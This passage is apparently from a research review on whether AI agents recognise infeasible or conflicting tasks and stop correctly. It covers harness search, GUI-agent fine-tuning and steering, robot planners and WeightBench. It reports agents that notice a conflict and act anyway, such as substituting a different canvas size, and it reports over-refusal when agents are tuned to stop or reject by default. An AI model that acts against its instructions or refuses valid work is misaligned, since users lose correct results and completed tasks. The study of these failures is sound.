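The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing the model's harness, meaning the prompts, checks and stopping rules around it, without training the model itself. In each of eight rounds, another instance of GPT-5.5 proposed three modified harnesses, and the researchers kept the best harness found so far.

They ran this search with two goals. One rewarded only correct stopping on blocked tasks, and the other also gave equal credit for each feasible task solved. The table gives the results on the tasks used for selection.

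| Tasks and goal | Blocked tasks: full standard met | Feasible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Command line, stopping only | 45.3% → 93.8% | not tested |
| Command line, stopping and solving | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Shop, stopping only | 42.2% → 60.9% | not tested |
| Shop, stopping and solving | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |

These gains are partly luck. Each candidate harness attempted each of the 64 blocked tasks once. If 24 equally good harnesses each meet the standard about half of the time, the best of them could score up to about 12 points above the average by chance. Chance could therefore explain the 11-point gain in stopping for the shop, although that search also improved solving. The rise from 45.3% to 93.8% on the command line is far too large to be due to chance alone.

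For a fairer test, the researchers ran three harnesses on 32 blocked and 32 feasible new shop tasks that had played no part in the selection, again with one run per task. They also asked for the probability that each task was feasible, in a separate test that did not affect the agent's actions.

| Harness | Full standard met (of 32) | Feasible tasks solved (of 32) | False abstentions | AUROC of stated probabilities |
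|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 8 | 19 | 0 | 0.631 |
| Selected for stopping only | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0.858 |
| Selected for stopping and solving | 10 | 19 | 0 | 0.825 |

Selecting for stopping alone cut the share of feasible tasks the agent solved from 59.4% to 28.1% and didn't improve stopping. The agent still attempted every feasible task but failed more often, for reasons the study doesn't establish. Feasible recall wouldn't detect this harm because it counts only whether the agent accepts a task, so a developer who changes how an agent stops also has to measure how many tasks it completes.

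The harness selected for both goals kept the original number of solves. Its two additional correct stops could easily be chance.

Both selected harnesses made the agent's stated probabilities much better at separating feasible tasks from blocked ones, but correct stopping barely changed. On the command line, the AUROC was already high and didn't rise, but stopping on the search tasks improved greatly. Better discrimination and better stopping therefore seem partly separate. The evidence is limited because the probabilities came from a different test, where the agent was asked directly about feasibility.

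The researchers did not fully test the selected command-line harnesses on new blocked tasks, so it is unknown whether the 93.8% would hold there. They tested both harnesses on 45 new feasible tasks, running each task three times. The harness selected only for stopping solved the task in 55.6% of runs and wrongly abandoned it in 4.4%, compared with 63.7% and 0.7% for the harness selected for both goals.

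### Obstacles that appear late

Agents did worst when the obstacle was hidden at the start. On the search tasks, the harnesses selected for both goals stopped correctly on four of nine hidden obstacles (44%) on the command line and five of 21 (24%) in the shop. These counts use a slightly easier standard that doesn't check the reason for stopping. For obstacles visible earlier, the rates were 65% to 97% on the command line and 67% to 68% in the shop. On the new shop tasks, none of the three harnesses stopped correctly on any of the 11 hidden obstacles.

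An agent can't tell before it starts that one of these tasks is impossible, because the task looks feasible until the agent opens the right record. The agent has to reconsider its judgement as it learns more.

Asking an agent to reconsider may help it judge whether a task is feasible. Using the harness selected for both goals, the researchers interrupted the shop agent just before it finished and made one neutral request to think again. The agent then corrected 58% of its wrong judgements about feasibility and reversed 2.5% of its right ones. It refused 12 of the 347 feasible tasks that it had previously judged correctly. The agent could look up more information after the request, so some corrections may come from new evidence rather than from reconsidering what it already knew.

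### Training agents that operate a screen

The harness search left the model unchanged, whereas *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of fine-tuning. Its agents see a screenshot of a phone and choose the next action, such as a tap or a swipe. Some instructions contradict themselves, such as one to click the delete button to save a file. Others contradict the screen, such as one to click a red button when every button is blue. The correct response to both is to end the task and report the failure.

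Without help, the ten models tested ended fewer than 10% of these tasks on average, although most chose the correct action for over 70% of feasible instructions. Some agents never checked the instruction. Others described the conflict and acted anyway, as GPT-5.5 may have done in the command-line tasks. When asked to open a 1024 × 1024 pixel canvas in a drawing app, one agent noted that this size was not available, then tapped 1920 × 1920 as the closest match.

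The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can read images, on 1,600 feasible and 1,600 conflicting instructions, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They compared it with three methods that leave the model's weights alone:

- a simple classifier that sees only the words of the instruction;
- a prompt that tells the agent to check the instruction against logic and the screen;
- the same prompt combined with steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it runs.

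To steer the model, the researchers compared its activations on matching feasible and conflicting instructions and found a direction that separates the two. They found another direction that separates ending a task from acting. When the activations on a new instruction are close enough to the "conflict" direction, the program adds the "end the task" direction to them.

| Method | Feasible: correct action | Contradicts itself: stopped | Contradicts the screen: stopped |
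|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| Classifier | 72.3% | 38.7% | 22.3% |
| Prompt | 73.2% | 39.4% | 42.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 71.6% | 88.9% | 48.6% |
| Prompt and steering | 70.8% | 69.0% | 71.2% |

The last two columns show infeasible recall for each kind of conflict. The study doesn't report feasible recall, but it must be at least as high as the share of correct actions, because wrongly ending a feasible task counts as an incorrect action. Tapping the wrong button also lowers this share, even though the agent hasn't declined the task.

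Fine-tuning raised infeasible recall by 79 and 35 points and lowered the rate of correct actions by fewer than three points. A model that had merely learned to stop more often would have lost far more correct actions. The fine-tuned model did better on conflicts within the instruction, perhaps because many of them can be recognized from the wording alone. Even the classifier, which can't understand the instruction, detected a fair number of them.

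When conflicts are rare, a small loss on feasible tasks can outweigh the benefit of fine-tuning. Suppose 20 of 1,000 instructions contain a conflict, half of each kind. The fine-tuned model would correctly stop on about 11 more of those 20 than the original, but it would choose the wrong response to about 25 more of the 980 feasible ones. If both errors are equally bad, fine-tuning helps overall only when more than about 4% of instructions contain a conflict. That threshold would be much lower where missing a conflict is the worse error, for example where one mistaken tap can delete a file.

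The fine-tuned model did worse outside its training data. On another benchmark, where agents should refuse to locate items that are missing or ambiguous, its rate of correct refusals rose from 19% to 52%, while steering reached 73%. On a benchmark of feasible phone tasks, its score fell from 78.4% to 75.2%, while steering left the score unchanged.

The researchers also wrote 50 longer tasks in which the conflict appears only after several steps. The original model and the fine-tuned one each handled one correctly. The prompt alone raised the number to six, and steering raised it to 18. The training examples all contained conflicts that the agent could see at once, which probably explains why fine-tuning didn't help with later ones. The conflicts in these long tasks resemble the hidden obstacles that GPT-5.5 failed to handle in the shop.

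Steering also shows how easily a method can make an agent stop more often without improving its judgement of when to stop. When Huang and colleagues added the "end the task" direction to every instruction instead of only those that looked like conflicts, correct actions on feasible tasks fell from 71% to 46% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 77% to 29% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for operating screens. The method's value therefore depends on how well it recognizes conflicts.

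### Robot planners and edits to neural networks

Models that plan a robot's actions also tend to go ahead with instructions they should decline or question. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) paired 1,250 photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined or asked for clarification most often, in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google developed for robots, did so in 16.5%. The models did so most often when an instruction named an object that wasn't there (41.3% on average) and least often when several objects fitted the description (2.6%). When several objects fitted, they usually picked one without asking.

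Many of these instructions are unclear rather than impossible. "Hand me my favorite drink" doesn't say which drink, and a person might reasonably guess. Only 50 of the 6,069 are physically impossible, like putting a keyboard inside a cup.

Telling the planner that it may decline and giving it examples raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's refusal rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. But the benchmark has no instructions that the robot should follow, so it doesn't test whether the planner also became more likely to refuse valid instructions. In *SoundnessBench*, models told to reject by default became more likely to reject sound proposals.

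An agent can often tell that a tool or object is missing by comparing the request with what is available. Other impossible tasks take much deeper analysis to recognise. In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), agents change the internal numbers, or weights, of other neural networks without retraining them. Five of the 42 tasks test whether an agent can distinguish impossible edits from difficult ones. An edit is impossible if it would require knowledge that the network never learned, and difficult but possible if the network has the skill but a fault is blocking it.

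Three Claude 5.5 models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on each of these tasks, which Marasini and colleagues regard as no better than guessing. Yet the strongest of them, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.829 at writing working networks from scratch. GPT-6.1-sol scored higher at writing networks (0.863) but only 0.260 at recognizing impossible edits. That low score doesn't show that its judgement is worse than guessing, because runs that broke the rules or ended without a valid submission counted as zero, and the model attempted each task only once.
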